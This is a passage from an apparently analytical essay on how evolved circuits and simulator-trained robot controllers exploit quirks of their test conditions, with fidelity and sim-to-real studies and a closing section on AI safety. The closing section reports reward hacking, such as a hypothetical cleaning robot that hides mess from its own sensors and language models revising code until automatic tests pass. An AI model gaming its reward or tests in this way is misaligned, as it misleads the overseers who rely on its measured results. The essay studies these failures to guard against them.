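Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*\* the target and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. The measured values came from 20 readings over two milliseconds.

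The first term rewards any output, even noise. Layzell added it because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only proper oscillation had made no progress. The 60 hertz limit guarded against circuits that score by picking up mains hum, which is 50 hertz in Britain.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency was unstable. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds for the circuits to score well. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms made the input sensitive enough to pick up the faint signals.

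Layzell had foreseen one stray signal and blocked it, but the evolved circuit used another. Rescoring the same circuit in a room without computers is equivalent to rescoring a solution in a corrected simulator. A circuit that works as a radio would have nothing to receive there and should lose most of its score.

Some other circuits on the board worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current reached 0 volts through it. Others oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on the next workbench. After a restart, these worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the board's switches in the original order, presumably because that order left some charge in the right place. Replacing the transistors in a typical successful oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

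### Matching a range of devices and conditions

These circuits passed their tests on real hardware, but their scores were mostly accurate only for one device in one room. Designers usually want something that works on many devices in many places. A single chip is in effect a very detailed simulator of all the other chips, and its quirks are equivalent to the simulator's errors. "Matched to the hardware" therefore has to mean matched to the whole range of devices and conditions in which people will use the result.

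Let *f*(*x*, *c*) be the performance of candidate *x* under conditions *c*, which include the chip, its temperature, the supply voltage and whatever is running nearby. Evolution on one chip looks for the first of these, but the designer wants the second:

$$\arg\max_x f(x, c_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_x \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\text{use}}\left[f(x,c)\right]$$

The calculation of the winner's expected error applies here as well. Split a candidate's score on one chip into its average over all chips and a part that is peculiar to this chip. Suppose that both parts vary equally between candidates, and that the second part is independent from chip to chip. If each candidate's fitness is its average over *K* chips, the variance of the peculiar part shrinks to 1/*K*, and the winner's expected performance on an average chip is

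$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+1/K}}$$

where *m* is again the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. With a total budget of 1,000 tests, more chips mean fewer candidates:

| Chips per candidate | Candidates | Winner's score on the test chips | Winner's performance on an average chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.01 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
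| 50 | 20 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Testing each candidate on five or ten chips gives a better circuit than testing it on one, even though the search tests far fewer candidates. With 50 chips, the search measures each candidate's quality almost exactly but has too few candidates to choose from. If the chips run in parallel, the extra tests take no extra time, so the search can test each of the 1,000 candidates on ten chips. The winner's performance on an average chip is then 3.09.

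This is close to what Thompson planned to do next. He wanted about ten FPGAs from separate batches, chosen to differ as much as possible, each at its own temperature and with varying supply voltages. Every candidate would run on all of them. According to Whitley and colleagues, he named the resulting apparatus the Evolvatron. Thompson expected the approach to help because his first circuit already worked over the whole 10-degree range the chip had passed through during evolution and had been so easy to adapt to new silicon. He also warned that the approach might not work, since no set of chips and temperatures can cover every combination of conditions.

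The approach resembles randomising a simulator, with real devices in place of simulated versions. Like randomisation, it only guards against variations that someone thinks to include. Ten chips in one laboratory all receive the same radio waves from the same computers, so averaging over them wouldn't have removed the evolved radio unless someone had also thought to vary the room.

Ten chips also prove less than it may seem. If a circuit fails on a share *q* of all chips, the chance that it works on *K* randomly chosen ones is

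$$(1-q)^K$$

A circuit that fails on one in five chips will still pass on all ten chips in a random set 11% of the time. Evolution selects for circuits that pass on the ten chips used to test them, so it will find such a circuit more often than chance would. A fair final check needs chips that were not used during evolution, like the three on which Whitley and colleagues tested their oscillator.

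### Scoring in simulation and on hardware

Stoica and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2000, mixtrinsic evolution. The name combines "extrinsic" evolution, which tests circuits in simulation, and "intrinsic" evolution, which tests them on the hardware. A mixtrinsic search scores candidates in both ways, so that neither kind of quirk pays. In its simplest form, each candidate could receive the lower of its two scores:

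$$F(x) = \min\left(F_{\text{sim}}(x),\; F_{\text{hw}}(x)\right)$$

Each circuit gets the lower of its scores in simulation and on the chip. A circuit that scores 10 in simulation through a simulator artefact but 1 on the chip therefore gets 1, as does a circuit that scores 10 on the chip through some accident of the silicon but 1 in simulation. An ordinary circuit that scores 6 on both gets 6 and ranks above them.

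The simulator serves here as one more test device. Unlike a real chip, it doesn't pick up signals from the laboratory's computers unless somebody programs it to, so it rules out circuits that rely on accidents ten chips in the same room would share. But it also rules out circuits that rely on any useful effect it omits, even one present on all real chips. Thompson's tone detector would have failed this test because it never worked in simulation. Layzell's genuine oscillators would also have failed, because they didn't oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected. The circuit that needed an oscilloscope did work in simulation once the model included the instrument's resistance, so a simulator that models the laboratory too closely can accept circuits that depend on such accidents.

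### Robots that evolve by walking

A chip can be tested every five seconds for weeks without noticeable wear. Time and wear matter much more when testing robots. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) reports evolution on a 5.5-kilogram, four-legged robot that can change the length of its own legs. This lets evolution change the body as well as the gait without anyone rebuilding the robot between tests.

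Each candidate had ten parameters, eight for the gait and two for the legs, and walked for up to a minute. The team scored speed and stability as separate objectives. Each run had 8 generations of 8 candidates, and the team did three runs per condition, for a total of 192 tests per condition. By comparison, *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* used 2,510 simulated tests in each of 20 runs to evolve a gait for the same type of robot. At 20 seconds per test, one of those runs would take 14 hours of walking on a physical robot.

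So few tests were enough because the team had made the problem easier beforehand. The controller could already make the robot take a step, and it moved one leg at a time to keep the robot balanced. Evolution only adjusted settings such as step length, height and timing. The team also capped the theoretical speed at ten metres a minute so that the robot wouldn't damage itself attempting something impossible.

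The two conditions were a 14.8-volt supply and a 12-volt supply. The lower voltage cut the strength and speed of the joints by about 20%. Gaits and legs evolved at 14.8 volts lost 38% of their speed and 17% of their stability at 12 volts. When the team evolved the robot at 12 volts from the start, it developed different legs and a different gait, and performed about as well as the full-voltage robot at low and moderate speeds. A battery causes the same drop in voltage as it runs down, so solutions matched to the real robot with a full battery are not matched to the same robot when the battery is low.

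The floor matters in a similar way. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (Nygaard, Howard and Glette, 2020) describes a second experiment, in which evolution on two types of carpet produced significantly different bodies. On new surfaces, each body did better when the surface was similar to the carpet it had evolved on. Here the dependence on test conditions was useful, because carpets of one type share properties that a robot can be adapted to.

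Each run at the two voltages took about an hour and each run on carpet just under two, so the two experiments took about 25 hours in total. Nygaard and colleagues write that sudden damage is more likely in longer experiments, that gradual wear affects the results, and that someone often has to intervene. In the voltage experiment, the team retested individual candidates ten times each on a different day to keep one day's set-up from distorting the results.

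According to the report on the voltage experiment, evolving in hardware avoids the reality gap completely. This is true of the gap caused by simulator errors, because no simulator is used. But Nygaard and colleagues add that a robot evolved in a laboratory will still behave differently where it has to work, unless it keeps evolving there.

Neither experiment produced anything as strange as the evolved radio, and both had little chance of doing so, because the controller allowed only sensible steps and each run had only 64 tests, compared with Thompson's 250,000. Rare exploits become likely only in large searches, so the slowness of testing on a real robot gives some protection against them.

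### Unmodelled physics as a fault or a resource

A circuit that works on only one chip is a failed design for an engineer who has to manufacture a million identical devices. Whitley and colleagues say that industry mostly evolves circuits in simulation for this reason. It is also hard to trust a circuit that nobody understands to keep working, because fitness tests last seconds and some electronic circuits run normally for a long time before suddenly changing their behaviour. Later analysis made this seem unlikely in Thompson's circuit, since every input pulse resets it to the same stable state, but the analysis took a great deal of work even though the circuit had only 32 cells.

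Thompson regarded the strange physics as the point of the experiment. People designing a circuit on paper have to divide it into parts and limit how the parts affect each other so that they can understand what it does. Evolution selects circuits only by how well they perform, so it doesn't need these limits. Thompson and colleagues (1999) hypothesized in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods leave most possible circuits unexplored. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his detector takes up much less silicon than a human design would, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

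Bird and Layzell argue that whoever writes a simulator has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device and how. A simulated circuit can't discover radio waves if the program doesn't include them. They conclude that evolving a truly new kind of sensor in simulation is practically impossible, and that it takes physical parts that respond to many influences and have no fixed function. The only earlier example they know of dates from 1958, when the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron sulphate solution, in which threads of metal grew and dissolved. He supplied more current whenever the threads responded as he wanted, and in about half a day he had trained them to distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz one.

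Bird and Layzell's argument is convincing for influences that the simulator leaves out. It doesn't show that the resulting sensors work well, and the evolved radio was a poor oscillator. They concede that circuits which exploit very particular conditions often generalise badly, and compare them to organisms that can specialise because their environment doesn't change.

Nygaard and colleagues use a similar argument against limiting the search to behaviours the simulator predicts accurately. They write that the best solutions often exploit the robot's dynamics and the peculiarities of its surroundings, which are also the hardest to simulate. They don't measure how often this happens, but the flapping wing that produced three times the predicted lift is one example that supports their claim.

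Both sides can be right, because the same quirk may be harmless in one application and cause failure in another, depending on whether it will still be there when the device is in use. The evolved radio relied on somebody else's computer, which was not part of the device. Whitley and colleagues mention work by Takahashi and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to adjust the timing of chips after manufacture, so that each chip's own imperfections no longer put its parts out of step. Researchers working on electronics for NASA missions have used evolution to restore the functions of a programmable chip at temperatures of up to 280 °C. In both of these chip projects, evolution tests the same device that people will use, so a solution may rely on any lasting property of that device.

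Tuning each device separately takes time. Thompson's circuit needed 100 generations to adapt to a new patch of silicon, or about seven hours at 50 five-second tests per generation. That might be acceptable for a spacecraft, but hardly for a chip sold by the million.

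## Whether higher fidelity means fewer unintended solutions

Most robots are too slow and fragile to test every candidate on, so designers still need simulators and have to decide how faithful to make them. Premise 4 of the argument for matching is that a more faithful simulator leaves a search fewer errors to exploit. But people use "fidelity" for several properties of a simulator, and improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

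### Detail, accuracy and appearance

A simulator can have higher fidelity because it computes more physical effects, models the effects that matter for the task more accurately, or produces camera images that look more like real ones.

| Kind of fidelity | Example of an improvement | Unintended solutions it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Simulating every leg joint instead of moving the body directly | Movements that no real leg could make |
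| Accuracy where the task is sensitive | Measuring how fast a motor can reverse | Manoeuvres that need the motor to reverse instantly |
| Visual realism | Tracing light rays to get the shadows right | Recognising objects by their artificial look |

Sensitivity has a simple mathematical form. Let ξ*ᵢ* be the simulator's parameters and Δξ*ᵢ* their errors. If the errors are small, the simulated score of controller θ is off by about

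$$J_{\text{sim}}(\theta) - J_{\text{real}}(\theta) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial J(\theta,\xi)}{\partial \xi_i}\,\Delta\xi_i$$

A simulator parameter can be badly wrong without doing harm if the score hardly depends on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of friction, which is critical when a robot handles objects but less important when an arm moves through free space. The survey calls a simulator adequate if the errors that matter for the task stay within what the controller tolerates, and recommends checking this with paired tests in the real world.

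However, the derivative in the formula depends on the controller. Sims's integration error hardly affected creatures that paddled slowly, but evolution then found creatures that exploited it by twitching. A designer who measures sensitivity with the current controller may therefore miss errors that matter for later ones.

More realistic images can remove visual shortcuts, but a partial improvement may create new ones. *Mirage2Matter* (2026) describes simulators that place computer-graphics objects in front of a photorealistic background. This mismatch can lead a controller to rely on the objects' artificial look, which real objects don't share. *Mirage2Matter* renders the objects and background the same way, and gives this as one reason for its better results on real robots.

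Extra detail also adds code and parameters that may themselves be wrong. In *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rebuild a real scene from photographs and give its objects physical properties. GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, estimates each object's density and stiffness from four pictures. But a full carton looks the same as an empty one, and Zhao and colleagues note that materials that look alike can behave very differently. They also vary the objects' properties during training, which should reduce the harm from a bad estimate.

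None of these improvements corrects a misspecified fitness function. Krcah's tall towers would score just as well in a perfect simulator, because real towers also reach a great height without jumping. Finer control can make the problem worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared controllers in simulated traffic whose commands were rounded to different levels of precision. With finer commands, the score that training maximised stayed about the same, but performance on what the designers wanted fell.

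### What a fixed budget buys

A more accurate simulator usually takes more computing time per evaluation, which leaves less time to test other candidates. The earlier model of the winner's expected error, in which σ is the typical size of the simulator's error, shows this tradeoff. Suppose that halving σ multiplies the computing time per evaluation by ten, and that the total time available is enough for 10,000 evaluations in the crudest simulator.

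| Typical error σ | Candidates | Winner's simulated score | Winner's error | Winner's true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 2.90 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 2.58 | 0.15 | 2.43 |

The simulator with σ = 0.5 produces the best robot. With σ = 0.25, the winner loses almost nothing on transfer, but it is the worst of the three because the search had only 100 candidates to choose from. A designer who looked only at the drop in score on transfer would pick the σ = 0.25 simulator and get a worse robot than the crudest simulator produces.

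Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 would be worthwhile even if each evaluation took almost 20 times as much compute. Halving it again, to 0.25, is worthwhile only if the compute per evaluation rises by a factor of no more than about 2.3. At σ = 0.25, so little error remains that a perfect simulator would improve the winner by only 3% for the same number of candidates.

These figures assume that candidates are independent and that errors are normally distributed, have the same spread for every candidate, and are unrelated to true performance. If the crude simulator is much less accurate for some kinds of candidates than for others, its result will be worse than the table shows. On the other hand, evolution needs many generations to make progress, so a run with only 100 tests may end before it has found anything useful.

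The rare bug from the earlier example, which one candidate in 1,000 triggers, can change the answer completely. The effect depends on which simulators contain it:

- If all three do, the winners' true performance is 1.06, 1.22 and 2.20, in the order of the table. The most accurate simulator now gives the best result, mainly because a search with 100 candidates meets the bug less than 10% of the time.
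- If only the crudest simulator has the bug, the one with σ = 0.5 wins by 2.90 to 1.06. It would still win if the budget covered only six evaluations in it.
- If the bug is in the code that reduced σ from 1 to 0.5, the crudest simulator gives the best result, at 2.72.

Adding detail can therefore make the result much better or much worse, depending on whether it removes a bug or introduces one.

### Training a walking robot without legs

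In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether more detailed physics helps robots learn to navigate. The robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point up to 30 metres away, given only the point's position relative to itself. It has a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and it tracks its own movement. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control the robot. Once a second, the network sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

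They compared two ways of simulating what happens next:

- **Kinematic.** The program moves the robot's body straight to where the chosen speeds would take it. If an obstacle is in the way, the robot stays where it was. The legs play no part.
- **Dynamic.** A walking program converts the chosen speeds into torques at the leg joints, and a physics engine computes the resulting motion and contacts 240 times a second.

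They did this for three four-legged robots (A1, Aliengo and Spot) in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. They trained each combination three times, for three days on eight graphics processors, and tested the controllers on 1,100 simulated routes.

The kinematic controllers did better even when the tests included the full leg physics. Among the A1 controllers trained in iGibson, those trained kinematically reached the goal in 62.1% of these tests, compared with 24.2% for those trained dynamically. The tests used a better walking program than the dynamic training did, because that program was too slow to train with. But when Truong and colleagues repeated the tests with the walking program from the dynamic training, the kinematic controllers still did better in all but one combination.

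They then ran the Spot controllers on the real robot in an office lobby that wasn't in the training data. Each row of the table covers 15 runs. SPL is a score that combines success with how direct the route was, and a close call means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success | SPL | Close calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 40% | 0.28 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | 67% | 0.47 | 12.9 |
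| Kinematic, Habitat | 100% | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| Kinematic, iGibson | 100% | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| Kinematic with measured noise, Habitat | 100% | 0.89 | 2.8 |

For the last row, the researchers sent the real Spot 6,000 random speed commands and measured how fast it moved. The routes became more direct when the kinematic simulation included errors as large as the differences between the commanded and measured speeds.

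One of the two reasons Truong and colleagues give for the result is speed. In one comparison, they trained A1 controllers until the controllers stopped improving. The kinematic ones trained for 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic ones trained for 50 million steps in seven days. The kinematic ones still succeeded 12 percentage points more often in tests with full leg physics.

The other reason is overfitting to inaccurate physics. For example, A1 controllers trained in Habitat's dynamic simulation succeeded in 49.8% of dynamic tests in Habitat but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same underlying physics engine. We can't tell from the tests on Spot how much each reason contributed, because the dynamic controllers were trained with less experience and a wrong model of the legs.

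The model was wrong because Spot's own walking program is secret. Truong and colleagues had to simulate a different one, so the model included a lot of detail about legs but didn't match how Spot walks. The substitute program could become unstable at high speeds in simulation, so the controllers learned to move slowly, and they often got stuck near obstacles on the real robot.

This is overfitting, but it doesn't look like exploitation. The simulator underrated fast walking, so the controllers learned to avoid it, much as a search would reject a wing whose lift the simulator underrated. The controllers trained in iGibson's dynamic simulation did better on the real Spot than in simulation, where they reached the goal in only 20% of runs. A controller that exploited the simulator's errors to raise its score should do worse on the real robot than in simulation.

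Like Jakobi's minimal simulations, the kinematic simulation models only what the controller needs. It was accurate about where the obstacles were and, in the version with measured noise, about how well Spot carries out a command. It also stopped the robot at walls, so it didn't have the sliding error that Kadian and colleagues had found in Habitat. The result is therefore evidence against adding detail, but not against accuracy in the things that affect the task. Truong and colleagues accept that the method needs a reliable walking controller on the robot, and say that high-fidelity simulators remain essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers.

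### Robot arms that learn from camera images

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study examined vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For each of five tasks, the model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations, with no real training data, and then controlled real arms.

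They generated the demonstrations in four versions of the simulator. Three had normal physics but differed in image quality. The best images used ray tracing with many light samples per pixel, the medium ones used ray tracing with few samples, and the plain ones used no ray tracing. The fourth version had the best images but absurd physics. Gravity was 0.05 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, so a bottle would take over six seconds to fall one metre, and the friction coefficient was 0.001 instead of 0.5.

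On the real robot, each model had 260 trials per task, or 520 for the cup, with varied backgrounds, lighting and objects. Adding up the trials gives these success rates:

| Task | Best images | Medium images | Plain images | Best images, absurd physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 50% | 46% | 13% | 40% |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 41% | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 12% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
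| Stack two bowls | 63% | 55% | 42% | 59% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 19% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 38% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of fidelity help, that visual realism matters more, and that improving the images beyond the medium version brings only marginal gains. However, the success rate for the cup rose from 23% to 41% with the best images.

The finding that images matter more than physics also depends on how much each was degraded. Absurd physics did more harm than medium images in three of the five tasks, but less harm than plain images in all five. There is no common scale for comparing missing shadows with missing gravity. Still, it is remarkable that a model trained in near-weightlessness stacked bowls nearly as well as one trained with normal physics.

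The training method probably explains part of this. These models imitated demonstrations, so nothing rewarded them for exploiting a physics error. Such an error could affect them only by changing the movements or scenes in the demonstrations. A search that maximised a simulated score in the same world might well have learned to move objects in ways that real gravity doesn't allow.

Jin and colleagues also trained some models further with reinforcement learning, which does maximise a score, but they didn't vary the simulator's fidelity in those runs. Average success rose from 18% to 53% in unfamiliar simulated scenes and from 6% to 33% on the real robot, so the gap between the two grew from about 13 to 20 percentage points. This fits the model of the winner's expected error, although the simulated and real tests weren't identical.

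Varying the scenes had a larger effect than either kind of fidelity. All the models in the table had trained with varied backgrounds, lighting, distracting objects, camera positions and table heights. Training without any variation, apparently on the same high-quality images, gave an average success rate of 7% on the real robot, less than half the rate for plain images with variation.

### How far the two studies conflict

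The general advice in the two papers conflicts, though most of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. Truong and colleagues suggest prioritising simulation speed over higher-fidelity physics for tasks with high-level commands, while Jin and colleagues write that higher fidelity consistently improves transfer.

Truong and colleagues mostly held training time constant, so more detailed physics meant less experience. Jin and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for every simulator, so better images did not reduce the amount of training data. Their comparison is like giving every simulator in the budget example the same number of candidates, in which case a smaller σ is always better. Their study shows that realistic images are useful, but not whether a larger number of plain images, made in the same computing time, would have been more useful.

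Visual realism also mattered little for the navigating robots, because a depth image contains no colours or lighting. In their physics simulation, Truong and colleagues left out leg movements that the real robot's controller would take care of, whereas Jin and colleagues inaccurately simulated the behaviour of the objects their robot had to handle.

Researchers disagree more directly about whether physics or appearance matters more. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to push a T-shaped object across a table to a target position by imitating both real and simulated demonstrations. When trained on ten real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and adding simulated ones raised this to 14. They then used a second simulator in place of reality so that they could vary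 the mismatch between simulation and reality, and concluded that accurate physics may matter more than visual realism for this kind of task.

They also found that perfectly realistic images made the robot perform worse. The physics of the two worlds differed, so the same scene required different movements in each. A model could learn both sets of movements if the images differed between the worlds, but not if they looked identical. Performance improved when they gave the model a label identifying the world instead.

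This problem arises only when training mixes two environments, so it doesn't contradict the benefit Jin and colleagues found from realistic images. How much the physics matters probably depends on the task. Friction affects where a pushed object ends up, whereas the bell in the other study stays in place and the arm only has to find it.

### A boat with slow motors

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, looked for the errors to which their controller was most sensitive, rather than changing detail or appearance as the earlier studies did. Their robot is a 1.35-metre catamaran that collects floating bottles by steering over them. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, sets the thrust of each of the boat's two propellers.

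In early tests, the boat didn't respond to commands as the simulator predicted. The team measured the signals inside the boat and found that the manufacturer's electronics limit how fast the thrust can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. They added this limit to the simulator and trained a controller with it. For comparison, they trained another the same way but without the limit.

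They tested these controllers under 14 conditions, with 15 target positions in each. The conditions included delayed position data, a weakened propeller, an off-centre load and errors in the camera's estimate of where the target was. They ran all 210 trials both in a second simulator, with separately written physics, and on the water. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. Some of the results on the water were:

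| Condition | Success | Average miss (metres) | Unnecessary turning (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Trained without the thrust limit | 73% | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| Trained without the thrust limit, delayed position data | 60% | 0.15 | 2.06 |
| Delayed position data only | 100% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Target position off by up to 50 pixels | 100% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| One propeller at half strength | 93% | 0.08 | 0.32 |

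The controller trained without the thrust limit swung from side to side and used about twice as much energy as the one trained with it. It had presumably learned to correct its course with quick changes of thrust, which the real boat can't make. The two training simulators differed only in the thrust limit, so this is good evidence for premise 4. Adding one measured effect removed a behaviour that failed on the hardware. The evidence comes from only one trained controller of each kind and 15 trials per condition.

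The problem had already appeared in the second simulator, which included the thrust limit. The controller trained without the limit still succeeded in 93% of trials there, but its unnecessary turning was 2.22 radians, compared with 0.21 for the other controller. Someone who checked only the success rate might have missed this.

Batista and colleagues conclude that simulators for this task should prioritise accurate modelling of the motors, then of the water, and that more realistic errors in target detection would add little. Detection errors matter less because they shrink as the boat approaches a bottle, so it can correct its course. An error in the camera image that misplaces a bottle by about a metre from six metres away misplaces it by less than ten centimetres from within two metres.

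However, they removed the thrust limit during training but added the camera errors only during testing. The controller they tested had already trained with some noise in its observations. They didn't test one trained without that noise, so the comparison doesn't quite show that modelling noise is unimportant.

They recommend raising fidelity where the controller is most sensitive, mildly randomising the rest, and using repeated field trials to find the next most important error. They also warn against generalising their finding that motors matter more than camera noise, because images mattered a great deal in the study by Jin and colleagues.

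### Choosing where to spend the effort

To decide whether a better simulator is worth its cost, a designer can run some unselected candidates both in simulation and on the hardware and compute the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. In the model, ρ equals 1/√(1+σ²), so a correlation of 0.71 corresponds to σ = 1 and one of 0.89 to σ = 0.5. Let *m*(*N*) be the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. If an improvement would raise the correlation from ρ to ρ′ but make each evaluation *c* times as expensive, it pays when

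$$\rho'\, m(N/c) > \rho\, m(N)$$

The designer has to guess ρ′ before building the better simulator, and the formula ignores rare bugs. What to improve depends on the task and on what the search has already produced:

- If the robot has its own reliable controller for walking or balancing, the simulator can leave those movements out and include measurements of how well the robot carries out commands.
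- If success depends on contact, or on how quickly the motors respond, those parts need measurements from the hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with the same main title, reports that controllers for legged robots now routinely transfer without further training when the simulator has randomised dynamics and learned motor models, while handling objects typically still takes some real data.
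- If the controller uses colour images, more realistic or more varied images are likely to help. If it uses only joint angles or distances, they won't.
- If nobody can measure the parameters that a new effect needs, it is safer to vary them widely or leave the effect out.
- If a high-scoring solution does something physically impossible, repairing that error comes before any general increase in accuracy, because a single bug can decide the outcome of a large search.
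- If the solution is physically possible but unwanted, the designer has to change the fitness function.

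## What the argument implies for present AI systems

People now run the same kind of search on much larger systems. Language models write programs and revise them until they score highly on an automatic test, and large neural networks practise robot movements in simulators that are themselves neural networks. These tests and simulators contain errors too, as Sims's integrator did, so the argument for matching should also apply to them. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause unintended harm, noticed the connection early.

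### How evolved solutions entered AI safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices. Lehman later applied the five problems to evolutionary computation, imagining that somebody had evolved the robot's controller. Each has a counterpart in evolutionary robotics:

| Problem | Cleaning robot | Evolved robot |
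|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster | Evolves in an empty room and never learns to avoid vases |
| Reward hacking | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Scores as a jumper by being tall |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask people about everything it might throw away | Gets one real trial for thousands of simulated ones |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Breaks a leg trying out a mutated gait |
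| Distributional shift | Takes its office habits to a factory | Evolves on a full battery and works on a low one |

Amodei and colleagues cite the evolved radio as an example of reward hacking. They use the term broadly enough to cover both misspecified fitness, where the designer's objective is flawed, and simulator exploitation, where the flaw is in the code or equipment that measures the objective. These two problems need different fixes.

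Two of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggest are similar to ones from evolutionary computation. One is to cap the reward, which would also have stopped the skipping gait that occasionally flew 1,000 metres. The other is to combine several measures of success, for instance by taking the lowest, as in mixtrinsic evolution. They point out that a cap doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes, and that one bad behaviour may score well on all the measures at once.

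### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

According to Lehman, most simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics contain only walls and the objects the task requires, so the robot has nothing of value to damage. He warns that simulations may not reveal safety-critical situations that the robot later meets in reality.

Modelling a simulator's existing contents more accurately doesn't correct for what it leaves out. If the shortest route across an office passes through a vase, a simulator without the vase will reward the shortcut however well it models a robot's wheels. Fixing this requires both adding the vase to the simulator and penalising its breakage in the fitness function.

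Running more tests in a simulator doesn't reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a hazard causes an accident in one real run out of 1,000. If the simulator includes the hazard, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one such accident, but without it even three million runs will produce none.

Lehman suggests using evolution to search for varied, dangerous situations in which a finished controller fails. Earlier researchers had evolved images that a neural network confidently misidentified. Such a search can also exploit simulator errors and report failures that would never happen on the hardware. These mistakes are less serious, since somebody can check each reported failure before acting on it. But the search can only combine hazards that its simulator can represent.

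### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Scalable oversight is the problem of using a quick, imperfect measure most of the time and a slow, accurate one occasionally. A person can glance at a cleaned office after every run, but can't spend hours inspecting it each time. Lehman notes that a simulator is to reality as the glance is to the inspection. He also counts as related work methods that estimate which evolved controllers will transfer from simulation to reality.

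Amodei and colleagues propose revealing the true reward to a learning system in only a small share of its runs. The system then has to learn which easier-to-measure signals predict that reward, and when. In an active version, it also chooses the runs in which the true reward is measured. The transferability approach of Mouret and colleagues similarly used a few physical walking trials of their quadruped.

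### Video models as robot simulators

The simulator that Ha and Schmidhuber trained on recordings of Doom had to predict only 64 numbers per frame. Current versions predict full video from several cameras. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. They used it to test controllers for a robot with two arms:

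1. Take an image from each of the robot's four cameras at the start of a task.
2. Give the images and a written instruction to the controller, which chooses the next movements.
3. Have the video model generate what the four cameras would show if the arms moved that way.
4. Feed the generated images back to the controller, and repeat for eight seconds of video.
5. Have a person watch the result and mark it as a success or a failure.

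Nobody has to write equations for friction or build a digital copy of each object. But the model learns physics entirely from its training videos, and it sometimes produces nonsense. In one example, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

The team compared eight controllers on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. To check the ranking, they used a measure called mean maximum rank violation:

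$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{j \in W(i)} \left|R_i - R_j\right|$$

*R*ᵢ is the real success rate of controller *i*, and *W*(*i*) contains the controllers that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to *i* (if there are none, the term is zero). Swapping two controllers with real success rates of 60% and 70% in an otherwise correct ranking of eight gives 0.025. Swapping two that differ by 50 percentage points gives 0.125, so mistakes between controllers with similar success rates have little effect on the measure.

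The team reports that the video model ranked the eight controllers accurately and that its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so they can help someone choose a controller but not judge whether it is reliable enough to use.

A correlation of 0.86 from the same study covers only a single controller under changes to the scene: a new background, a small or large distracting toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble. But if the figure was computed from those four conditions alone, it is weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers reach a correlation that high about 7% of the time.

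The study also addresses Lehman's worry about missing hazards, since an image generator can add a hazard to the first frame. When told to close a laptop with scissors on it, the simulated robot closed it on the scissors. When told to grab a block quickly, it touched a person's hand. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is a good use for an imperfect simulator because the real-world tests confirmed each prediction, though they don't show how many hazards the video model missed.

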